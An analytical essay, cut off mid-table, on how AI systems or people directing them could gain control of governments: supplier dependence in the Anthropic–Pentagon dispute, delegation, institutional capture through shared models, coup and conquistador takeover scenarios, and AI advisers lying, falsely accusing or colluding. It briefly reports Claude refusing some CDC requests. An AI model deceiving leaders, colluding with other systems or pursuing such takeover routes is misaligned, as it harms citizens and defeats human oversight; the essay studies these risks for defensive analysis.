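Anthropic wanted to keep its two limits on the military's use of Claude, but it had much less ability to interrupt the service. The limits were contract terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. The military version had a monitoring feature that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the feature could not intervene. The government's original justification relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once it was in use, but government lawyers later abandoned that claim.

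Anthropic could still influence what Claude would do by training it before delivery. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious. But the episode shows how a supplier could use training to withhold part of a service without a remote switch.

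This possibility mattered in the second of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, but objected to the wider penalties.

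The removal continued because the appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force, refusing to suspend it on 8 April and upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerned what the company did, whatever its motive. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

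The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could cover any supplier able to push software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Almost every software company can do one or the other, so this reading would give the American government a legal way to remove many suppliers before they used their position.

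Katsas's concern fits the theory well, because a customer that depends on a model has good reason to care whether the supplier can stop the model from working. But there is little evidence that Anthropic meant to exploit the department's dependence. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier, which would have weakened any threat to withdraw. The government could also hurt Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the agreement of July 2025 was worth.

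People at Anthropic decided on the limits, argued for them and went to court. Nothing in the dispute shows that Claude sought influence or tried to avoid removal. The case is therefore evidence about how a government deals with a company it depends on, and only indirectly about how it would deal with a misaligned system.

### One supplier and AI as a whole

The department replaced Claude with other AI systems, including ChatGPT and Grok. This showed that it could manage without one supplier, but did not test whether it could manage without AI.

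These two kinds of dependence can differ greatly in size. Suppose an office produces 100 units of work a month with its present AI system. A rival system would let it produce 95, and without any AI it would produce 50. While it changes from one system to another, it produces 80. These invented figures give the following results over two years:

| Choice | Time to change | Total output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
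| Keep the present system | None | 2,400 | 0 |
| Switch to a rival that staff already use | 1 month | 2,265 | 135 |
| Switch to a rival that is new to the office | 6 months | 2,190 | 210 |
| Stop using AI | None | 1,200 | 1,200 |

If the rival is new to the office, the present supplier can demand concessions worth up to 210 units before the office would be better off switching. If staff already use the rival, the limit falls to 135. Michael drew a similar lesson from the dispute, telling reporters that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model and should have several.

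Having several suppliers doesn't reduce the 1,200 units that the office would lose by giving up AI, and it may encourage staff to rely on AI for more of their work. One official told Vincent that he now refuses to see his team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Some Pentagon staff did go back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel after losing Claude. Their experience gives some idea of what working without AI would be like, but only for certain tasks and while other models were on the way. An army used to choosing a thousand targets a day with AI would find it much harder to go back to human analysts.

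This larger dependence gives nobody bargaining power unless the suppliers act together. Anthropic could not enforce its limits while Hegseth could turn to companies that had agreed to any lawful use. The outcome might have been different if one company had owned all the leading models, if the companies had agreed on common terms, or if misaligned systems from different companies had cooperated.

The suppliers' views overlapped in 2026. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines" on military use. OpenAI still announced a deal for classified work within hours, then added protections against surveillance after criticism from the public and its own staff. A department that wanted a supplier with no such limits therefore could not count every AI company as an alternative.

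## Holding authority by lawful delegation

An institution may give a supplier or an AI system power unintentionally, by relying heavily on it, or deliberately, by delegating its right to decide. Officials treat the decisions of whoever holds this delegated authority as orders they have a duty to carry out, so the holder does not have to win each argument or be hard to replace.

### Why people obey lawful orders

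People obey those in power partly out of fear, habit and self-interest, but Weber thought that rulers also need people to believe in their right to command. He called authority legitimate when people hold this belief, and described three grounds for it.

Under traditional authority, people obey a king or a village elder because custom says they should. Charismatic authority comes from a person's seemingly extraordinary gifts, like those of a prophet or a war hero, and it fades if the miracles or victories stop. Legal authority comes from rules. People obey a tax inspector because the law gives her office certain powers, and they would obey her successor for the same reason. Most governments mix the three.

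Legitimacy saves those in power a lot of effort. If a tax office had to convince every taxpayer that its demand was fair, or send officers to every house, it would collect very little. Most people pay because they accept the demand as valid, even if they dislike the tax. The office needs force only for the few who refuse, and the police who apply it are also following lawful orders.

An AI system could gain legal authority more easily than the other two kinds, because legal authority attaches to offices and procedures rather than to personal qualities. Drivers already obey a machine when they stop at a red light on an empty road, because traffic law requires it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that authority can attach to a machine's outputs through delegation and an organisation's rules, even if the machine doesn't understand its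 role as a human would. They offer this as a question for research.

Legal authority also has limits. The rules that require a clerk to obey an office also define what that office may order. If a system authorized to award housing grants ordered an army unit to move, no soldier would have a duty to comply.

### Four steps of delegation

Suppose that a government office awards grants and wants an AI system to do more of the work. It can delegate the decisions in four steps:

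| Step | What the system does | If the official does nothing | What the official keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Suggests who should get a grant | Nobody gets a grant | The whole choice, including applicants the system did not suggest |
| Decide subject to approval | Chooses, then asks for consent | Nobody gets a grant | The right to refuse |
| Decide subject to veto | Chooses, then gives notice | The grant goes ahead | The right to stop it before a deadline |
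| Decide alone | Chooses and pays | The grant goes ahead | The right to inspect past decisions, change the rules or end the delegation |

Engineers sometimes use finer scales. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, for example, distinguished ten levels of automation in a 1978 study of undersea vehicles.

When the official moves from approving the system's decisions to only being able to veto them, decisions she is too busy to review go ahead instead of waiting for her. Even when the system decides alone, the office can normally take the power back, though a law or contract may make this difficult.

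### How much time approval takes

Suppose that one official must approve 5,000 decisions in 24 hours. She has about 17 seconds for each if she works without a break, and less than six if she works an eight-hour shift. The people who checked the British government's Consult tool took slightly longer over each answer, and their task of matching answers to themes was simpler than deciding whether a family could repair its home.

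If the official spends five minutes on each decision, she can examine 96 in a shift, or about 2 per cent. It would take 53 people to examine them all. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, if a boss is informed about 2 per cent of decisions and a subordinate about 95 per cent, the subordinate has real authority over roughly 93 per cent.

The other 4,904 decisions would have to wait for her approval. As the queue grew, her superiors would probably either press her to approve decisions unread or let them take effect unless she vetoed them. Either way, the system would make nearly every decision, but if she approved them unread, she would also be answerable for them.

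She could instead examine 96 decisions chosen at random and hold up the whole batch if she found a problem. If the system had biased 100 of the 5,000 decisions, her sample would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had biased only ten, the chance would be 18 per cent. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a system that often favours one side, but likely to miss one that does so only in a few important decisions. To guard against that, she should read the most important decisions herself and identify them without relying on the system.

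Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a one-word approval may follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. He worries more about explanations that sound informative but serve only to win approval than about brief approvals. He cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

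Lumbroso proposes that every important decision should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that an outsider can test it. For example, if a system rejects an application because the accounts are two years old, it should accept the same application with new accounts, and an auditor can check this by resubmitting it. His main examples come from his own projects, and he does not present them as controlled evidence.

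The same requirement could apply to officials who overrule a system. Lumbroso describes a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges could depart from a computed risk score. Judges treated defendants with the same score differently, in a pattern related to race. They did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study. Giving a human wide discretion is therefore not always a good safeguard.

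### How Robert Moses built up unelected power

Robert Moses shows how much power one person can gain through lawful delegation. He lost the only election he ran in, for governor of New York in 1934. Yet for more than 40 years he directed much of the building of parks, bridges and expressways in and around New York City, and at one point he held 12 public posts. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) explains how he gained and kept them.

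Robert Moses was very good at drafting laws. In 1924 he wrote the act that created the Long Island State Park Commission, and Governor Al Smith made him its president. The act gave him a six-year term, while governors served two-year terms. It also let the commission take land by "appropriation", which an old conservation law defined so broadly that the commission's agents could walk onto a property and claim it for the state. Few legislators seem to have noticed what the term allowed, and legislators could also miss what a clause drafted by AI allows.

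Moses's strongest protection came from a public authority, a body that borrows money to build something and repays it from charges such as tolls. New York's legislators had expected the Triborough Bridge Authority to close once it repaid its bonds. In the late 1930s Moses rewrote its statute so that it could spend its tolls on further projects and issue new bonds before paying off the old ones, which meant it never had to close.

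Moses also wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with bondholders. The United States Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so the city and the state had lawfully given up their right to change those powers without the bondholders' consent.

Moses often got his way by threatening to resign, because governors and mayors thought they needed him. In 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller asked him to hand one of his state park posts to the governor's brother Laurance. Moses threatened to leave his other state posts as well, and Rockefeller let him leave.

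He still had Triborough, with its tolls and contracts. In 1968 Rockefeller merged it into a new transport authority. Chase Manhattan Bank, which represented the bondholders, had sued to stop the merger, but it settled in return for higher interest on the bonds. The bank's president was David Rockefeller, another of the governor's brothers. Moses, by then 79, became a consultant with no real say.

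The contracts had protected the bondholders' money and the authority's powers, but not Moses's job. Once the bondholders had a better offer, they had no reason to defend him.

A company might get similar protection for an AI system. For example, a city could borrow money for a toll road and promise the lenders that the company's system would set the tolls. A later mayor would need the lenders' consent to remove it. But the system could not make such a contract itself, and the lenders would probably agree to its removal if someone else guaranteed their income.

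### An AI minister and an AI party leader

Albania has given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant for the country's online public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it to his new cabinet to tackle corruption (AP, 2025). He said that AI would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). This would have let the system decide alone.

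But Diella was never legally a minister. The presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports the court's view that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the Council of Ministers. The court added that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever legally holds a power remains responsible for anything they do with AI. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court also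 said public bodies must be able to suspend an AI system if someone might have tampered with its data.

ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the court found it had no jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen, so it did not rule on whether Diella's appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented because they wanted to decide the case on its merits. They argued that a minister must be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility.

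A year after the appointment, Diella was doing much less than Rama had promised. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of Albania's procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. Officials therefore still award public contracts.

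In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of central purchasing. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and help prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a file on each business. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said the process would be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders could check every page. The AI's role in these plans is closer to recommending than to deciding alone. But 24 Orë's *95% e shërbimeve online, synojmë një proces prokurimi tërësisht përmes inteligjencës artificiale* (2026) reports that Rama still wants AI to run the whole procurement process one day.

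If he succeeds, the people who run the system could gain a great deal of real authority. Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and operates it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and have charged the agency's director. ABC Color notes no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing. But if Diella chose the winners of tenders, a corrupt AKSHI official could steer contracts from every ministry by changing Diella's criteria.

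A small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, named an AI as its leader. After the party's heavy election defeats in 2025, Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, took over from its founder, Shinji Ishimaru. Pogled.info's *Каракас, промптът и Конституцията*, an opinion piece hostile to such experiments, reports that Okumura's first official decision was to declare that an AI was the real leader and he was only its assistant. He said the AI would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources, but would not dictate its members' political activities.

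Japanese law requires a political organisation to register its representative's name, address and date of birth, so a person must still be accountable for the party. The party won no seats in the Tokyo assembly or the national parliament in 2025, which left any leader with little power. It is unclear what, if anything, the AI has decided since, and by late 2026 there was no clear sign that the AI had any say over government.

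### Legal limits on delegation

Under an old rule of common law, a delegate may not delegate further. A legislature that gives a power to a tribunal has chosen who should use it, so the tribunal should not pass it to somebody else. According to Mondaq, the rule in Canada applies to decisions that need judgement, not to clerical work. The legislature can allow further delegation, expressly or by implication, but the new decision-maker must then have standards to follow. The rule can therefore stop a tribunal from quietly handing its decisions to an AI system, but it probably would not stop a legislature from doing so openly.

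The Superior Court of Quebec applied the rule to AI in 2026. A health care provider had claimed about $1.2 million from the province's health ministry, and an arbitrator had rejected the claim as too late. The provider's lawyers then found that the arbitrator's reasons cited four decisions and several articles that did not exist. The arbitrator had used AI to draft the reasons. The court set aside the award even though Quebec law makes arbitral awards hard to overturn. It accepted that arbitrators may use AI for research and administrative tasks but held that they must write their decisions themselves.

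The arbitrator had kept the formal right to decide, but the court treated writing the reasons as part of the arbitrator's job as well. The provider's lawyers discovered that AI had written the reasons only because it had cited sources that did not exist. If the sources had been real, the lawyers might never have suspected it. The rule will become harder to enforce as AI systems make fewer mistakes.

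Company law has clearer rules about who can hold office. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be human, while a British company needs at least one human director. But these rules do not stop directors from following an AI system's advice. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL had no legal vote, but the firm's managing partner later said the board had agreed not to invest without its support. If so, the algorithm could block an investment without being a director.

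British law imposes some of a director's duties on a "shadow director", a person outside the board whose instructions the directors usually follow. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a shadow director, but someone who used one to instruct the board might be. The law exempts professional advice, and a company that sold an AI adviser would probably try to rely on that exemption.

Under European Union (EU) law, it sometimes matters who effectively makes a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises. European data protection authorities say that an agency cannot avoid the rule by having an official approve each decision with a click, because such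 token involvement does not count.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's credit scores, which banks used to decide whether to lend to them. The court ruled that the score was an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it. On this view, a system can legally make a decision even when a human formally signs off on it. But the right protects individuals, so a company that lost a public contract could not use it.

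The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The people who oversee them should also know that people tend to rely too much on machines. However, the list of high-risk uses does not include public procurement or briefing a minister, and the Act exempts military systems.

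Rules that try to limit real authority depend on evidence of how officials reach their decisions. An official's record of approving every recommendation proves little, because all the recommendations may have been good. An auditor could learn more by secretly adding 100 recommendations with known errors to the 5,000 in the official's queue, and removing them before they took effect. If the official approved 95 of them, her right to refuse would be little more than a formality.

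At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that his main concern was AI that could improve itself without human direction, rather than officials delegating decisions to AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

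Burnham's statement did not change the law or define control. If control means only a formal right to refuse, an official with 17 seconds for each decision still has it. But the first safeguard Burnham proposed also requires that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which the official could rarely do in 17 seconds.

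## Whether rivals and constitutional checks would prevent control

Controlling a ministry, or even a president's office, is not enough to control a country, because courts can strike down a president's orders and a legislature can refuse to fund them. To dominate a society through its existing institutions, an AI system or the person directing it would have to control several of them at once, or one strong enough to overrule the rest. Constitutions divide power partly to make this difficult, and rival politicians, companies and states make it harder.

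### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), the political scientist who developed the idea, argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they disagree more, and when each is more united internally.

Suppose a country spends 6 units on its army, the president would like to spend 3 and the lower house would like to spend 4. Each accepts any amount closer to its ideal than 6 is. The president would therefore agree to anything between 0 and 6, and the house to anything between 2 and 6, so together they could cut spending to as little as 2. If a senate that wants to spend 7 must also agree, no cut is possible, even if an AI system controls both the president and the house.

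Countries differ greatly in how many veto players they have, meaning people or bodies that must agree before a law can change. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, counts many in the United States and Italy, but only one in Britain and Greece. Whoever controlled a British cabinet with a loyal majority could change the law much more easily than someone who controlled the White House. The number can also fall without any change to the constitution. If one disciplined party wins the presidency and both chambers, its leader may be able to secure the agreement of all three. James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, thought that the more two chambers differed, the less likely they were to join in "sinister combinations".

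Veto players can block new laws, but governments can do a great deal under existing ones. A president can open an investigation or dismiss an official without asking the legislature. Tsebelis expects officials and judges to become more independent where legislators find it hard to change the law. An AI system that steered a government agency might therefore have the most freedom in countries with many veto players.

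Veto players can also give their power away. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the right to make laws without it. The constitution required a two-thirds majority, which Hitler got by intimidating members who could have refused. His government had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers filled the building during the vote.

### When several bodies fall together

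Suppose an actor needs to capture five bodies: the presidency, both chambers of the legislature, the highest court and the army command. It has a 60 per cent chance of capturing each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of capturing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. If it always captures either all five or none, the chance is 60 per cent. The chance cannot be higher, because capturing all five requires capturing the first.

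One thing that could link the five bodies is the AI they use. Suppose each body relies on a single AI model, the actor has a 60 per cent chance of gaining control of any given model, and whoever controls a model controls every body that relies on it. The number of separate models then makes a large difference:

| Separate models among the five bodies | Chance of capturing all five | Chance of capturing at least one |
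|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% |
| 2 | 36% | 84% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

If institutions use different AI models, an actor is much less likely to capture all of them but almost certain to capture at least one. This is usually worth the risk, because one captured body cannot rule alone. It is more dangerous in a country where many bodies can veto legislation, because one captured chamber could block a law to remove the AI from the others.

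*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how a shared AI adviser could influence many people at once who would otherwise act separately. In one invented scenario, an army has several AI advisers to choose from, but most members use the most capable one. A few senior officers take control of this adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that the army supports a coup and that the coup has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because they seem inevitable, so officers who might have resisted together each decide not to resist alone.

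Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. In this scenario the army already had several, which would have helped only if enough officers had consulted a different provider's AI. Providers may also be less independent than they look. The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, so a list of its contractors would have suggested that it used a wider range of models than it did.

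The five captures could also affect one another directly. A president appoints judges and generals, so an actor who controls the president may find the court and the army easier to capture. If the chance of success rises from 60 per cent for the first body to 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent for the next four, the chance of capturing all five is about 29 per cent. But the first capture might instead alarm everyone else and make later ones harder. If the chances fall from 60 per cent to 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the chance of capturing all five falls to 0.7 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether early gains attract supporters or opponents.

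### Whether people would adapt

One reason to expect opponents is that many people already want power and watch one another closely. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a similar argument from a friend of its author, who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders quickly find any easy profit and remove it by trading. If politics works the same way, people will soon notice a new method of gaining influence and either copy it or find a defence, as when rival election campaigns both use AI. People also become suspicious when strange things start to happen, unlike a computer program, which keeps the same flaw until someone repairs it.

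The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over states anyway. They still had to work with other powerful people, but twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI system could therefore pick an ambitious person and help him take over a country. It could also back several such people at once, drop those who failed and give more help to those who made progress.

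Some would say that these dictators were simply lucky to live in times of crisis. The author answers that Lenin failed for years before war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI system could wait for one too. Hitler and Lenin also wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that more than luck was involved. AI might also cause a crisis itself, for example by putting many people out of work.

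These examples prove that the market for power is not perfectly efficient, but they include only people who succeeded, so they can't show how often an attempt succeeds. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing several people would improve the odds. If 50 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40 per cent. But their chances would not be fully independent, because candidates for the same office compete with one another, and journalists who discovered who was helping one of them would start looking into the others.

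A successful candidate might also turn against the AI system that helped them, just as the winner of an election can ignore the people who helped them win. Stalin ordered the killing of several men who had helped him gain power. A dictator with an army could switch off or replace an AI adviser, unless he had come to depend on it or trust it completely.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives historical examples in which early gains attracted supporters. In 1519 the Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When the city rose against the Spaniards, they escaped to Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion. By the final assault in 1521, about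 1,000 Spaniards were fighting alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, making up about 1 per cent or less of their own side.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He captured the emperor, gave orders through him, and later ruled through a puppet. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean with the help of local allies.

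Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, thinks the conquistadors won because their technology, strategy and diplomacy were slightly better than their opponents'. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He concludes that an AI system would not need godlike powers to take over. It might advise one human faction until that faction defeated the others, and by then the AI might have become the real ruler.

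Readers objected that the conquests owed much to disease, since smallpox killed huge numbers of people in the Americas. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his lesson applied "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success and that, by his account, smallpox spread in Mexico only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage. But the historian Matthew Restall lists disease among the causes of the Aztec defeat, along with local rivalries and Spanish steel, according to the news outlet ICT. Even if Kokotajlo is right to drop the caveat, his two clearest examples of a small group overthrowing an empire come from places that epidemics had badly weakened.

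Historians make the more basic objection that the conquerors were not a small group. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that local people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the period and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated great empires. In one of them, Stefan Rinke argues that the Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful for their own political aims. Local leaders often started these alliances.

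This weakens any claim that 500 people can conquer millions, but it fits Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spaniards still broke their treaties and took control afterwards. A political party might likewise use an AI system to defeat its rivals and later find that it could not get rid of the system. But the Spaniards took a long time to establish control. Restall argues that the conquest was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century, and in the early years the Spaniards left much of the local power structure in place.

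Kokotajlo also responds to the objection that he chose unusual cases. He argues that three such successes from one small region in a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He says he found Afonso only after predicting that a third case would exist. Asked at the talk about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas without finding much, and that some attempts on India had probably failed too. Dyck reviews a book about Pedro de Alvarado, who conquered much of Guatemala but failed to win a share of Peru. Calculating a success rate from the three cases would require a full list of attempts.

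The cases also provide little evidence about strong and united opponents. *Myths of military revolution*, a study of European expansion before the Industrial Revolution, attributes that expansion partly to local allies but especially to the Europeans' deference to powerful states outside Europe. Afonso took ports and left the inland empires alone. If AI systems followed the same pattern, deeply divided countries would be in much more danger than united ones.

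### Whether AI advisers would expose one another

The conquistadors won even though they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could also take over while competing fiercely with one another. But competition between AI systems could help people if it led them to report one another's lies.

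Suppose an adviser wants a war and tells a president, falsely, that a neighbouring country is about to attack. A second adviser needs a reason to expose the lie, so it must not want the same war. A copy of the first adviser probably would. The second adviser also needs to see the same evidence. If only the first reads the original intelligence reports, the second can do little more than comment on the first one's summary. Finally, the president must be able to tell which of them is right. Photographs of empty barracks might convince her, but conflicting opinions about what the neighbour's leader is thinking would not.

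Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the second adviser has a reason to speak, a 70 per cent chance that it has the evidence, and a 60 per cent chance that the president can judge the dispute. If these are independent, the chance that she detects the lie is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. With three such advisers, the chance that at least one has both a reason to speak and the evidence rises from 56 to 91 per cent, and the chance that she detects the lie rises to 55 per cent. Adding more advisers cannot raise it above 60 per cent, because she still has to judge what they tell her. At that point she would gain more from better staff, or from asking for evidence that outsiders can check.

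Advisers with different goals may also accuse one another falsely. If the second adviser wants the first one's job, it may call every inconvenient claim a lie. The president learns something from an accusation only if the adviser makes it more often when the claim is false than when it is true. A record of the adviser's earlier accusations would not show that its new ones are reliable, for the same reason that a record of good advice does not prove loyalty.

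Having many AI advisers would not help if they colluded. Two systems with different goals might each stay silent about the other's lies, much as legislators trade votes on bills they do not care about. Copies of one model might collude without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. Forethought also warns that the head of a company could make its AI systems secretly loyal to him. If the president and the leader of the opposition both bought advice from that company, each could get misleading advice that served the company's head.

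Collusion has weaknesses too. Each member must trust the others to keep quiet, and a government could offer a large reward to the first system that exposes the rest. This would tempt a system only if it valued the reward more than its expected gain from colluding. The government could also give one adviser a briefing with a planted falsehood and see whether the others report it. Silence would suggest collusion, but a correct report would prove little if the systems could recognise the test, as with staged decisions.

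### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Rivals can check one another only if their AI systems are similarly strong. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that if AI made everyone equally persuasive, more people would compete for power and power would be spread more evenly. Another replied that a small group with the most expensive machines might instead pull far ahead of everyone else.

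Forethought's report is mainly about the second possibility. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the strongest AI, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But it expects access to become much narrower. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to build the best systems, and the first company to automate its own research may leave the others behind. A government might also merge the leading projects for national security.

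Access may narrow inside each project as well. A company might keep its most dangerous systems from the public and most of its staff, while its chief executive or the head of state insisted on having access. If AI systems also replaced the company's researchers, few people would know what its newest systems could do.

A head of state with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan election campaigns, find weaknesses in the constitution and decide which laws to enforce against which opponents. Each step might be legal or nearly so, and the opposition's lawyers would have only weaker AI to help them work out where the steps were leading. In Forethought's version of this scenario, the president's party wins by a landslide, he invokes emergency powers after blaming a crisis on a foreign country, and he eventually dissolves the legislature. The legislature's vetoes remain in the constitution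 throughout, but legislators lose the ability to use them.

Replacing officials with AI would remove another check that a count of veto players leaves out. Even a dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, who sometimes disobey orders or leak them to journalists. If AI systems did their work and obeyed only the leader, he would no longer need the officials' cooperation.

Forethought's scenarios are illustrations, and they require AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. No company had a monopoly in 2026, when the Pentagon could replace Claude with ChatGPT and Grok. But competition does not guarantee wide access to the newest models, because companies use them internally for months before releasing them. Forethought argues that this delay would matter much more if AI had started to improve itself quickly.

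Forethought's main remedy is to share access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. Ideally it would make this AI available to the public or, if that were too dangerous, to many people across the company, its auditors, the executive and the legislature. Sharing access conflicts with the usual way of keeping dangerous technology safe, which is to let as few people as possible use it. A legislature might resolve part of the conflict by giving its staff an AI adviser that matches the president's at studying laws and budgets but not at designing weapons.

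Forethought also wants companies to put limits on political misuse into their contracts with governments, and notes that a government cannot change such terms by itself. But a government can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it could not make Anthropic drop its two limits. Having several suppliers protects a government from any one company, but also lets it more easily avoid a company that refuses. Congress could set the same limits for every supplier, but the president could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

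## How quickly control could be gained

Congress can limit the political use of AI only if it acts before a person or AI system has gained enough power to stop Congress from acting. How long Congress would have depends partly on how fast that person or system can plan, and partly on how long other people take to act. A fast AI system might cut the planning from months to minutes, but it would still have to wait for a parliament in recess to return.

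### Where the waiting comes from

The table gives rough lengths for the main waits.

| Wait | Usual length | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Up to four years for an American president, up to five for the British House of Commons | An early election, or a change of leader in mid-term |
| Appointment | A day for a personal adviser, often months for a post that needs the US Senate's consent | A post that needs nobody else's consent |
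| Procurement and certification | Months to years | An update to software the institution already uses |
| Legislation | Months to years | Powers under an existing law |
| Litigation | Months for a first ruling, often years with appeals | A temporary court order |
| Trust | Months to years | A good reputation gained elsewhere |

Trust takes time to build because an adviser, however fast it thinks, has to wait for events to prove it right. If a leader needs to see 20 correct calls in a row before she trusts an adviser, and she asks for one a week, that will take about five months. If she asks only about major decisions, and makes one every three months, it will take five years.

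Planning and waiting can't be fully separated. Good planning can shorten a wait by preventing mistakes that would lead officials to send an application back. People can also plan while they wait, in which case faster planning saves little time.

### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the relevant arithmetic in 1967. He was interested in computers, but it applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

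overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a route to power takes 18 months, with three spent on planning and 15 on waits that nobody can shorten. Then p is 3/18, or one-sixth.

| Planning speed | Planning (months) | Waiting (months) | Total (months) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
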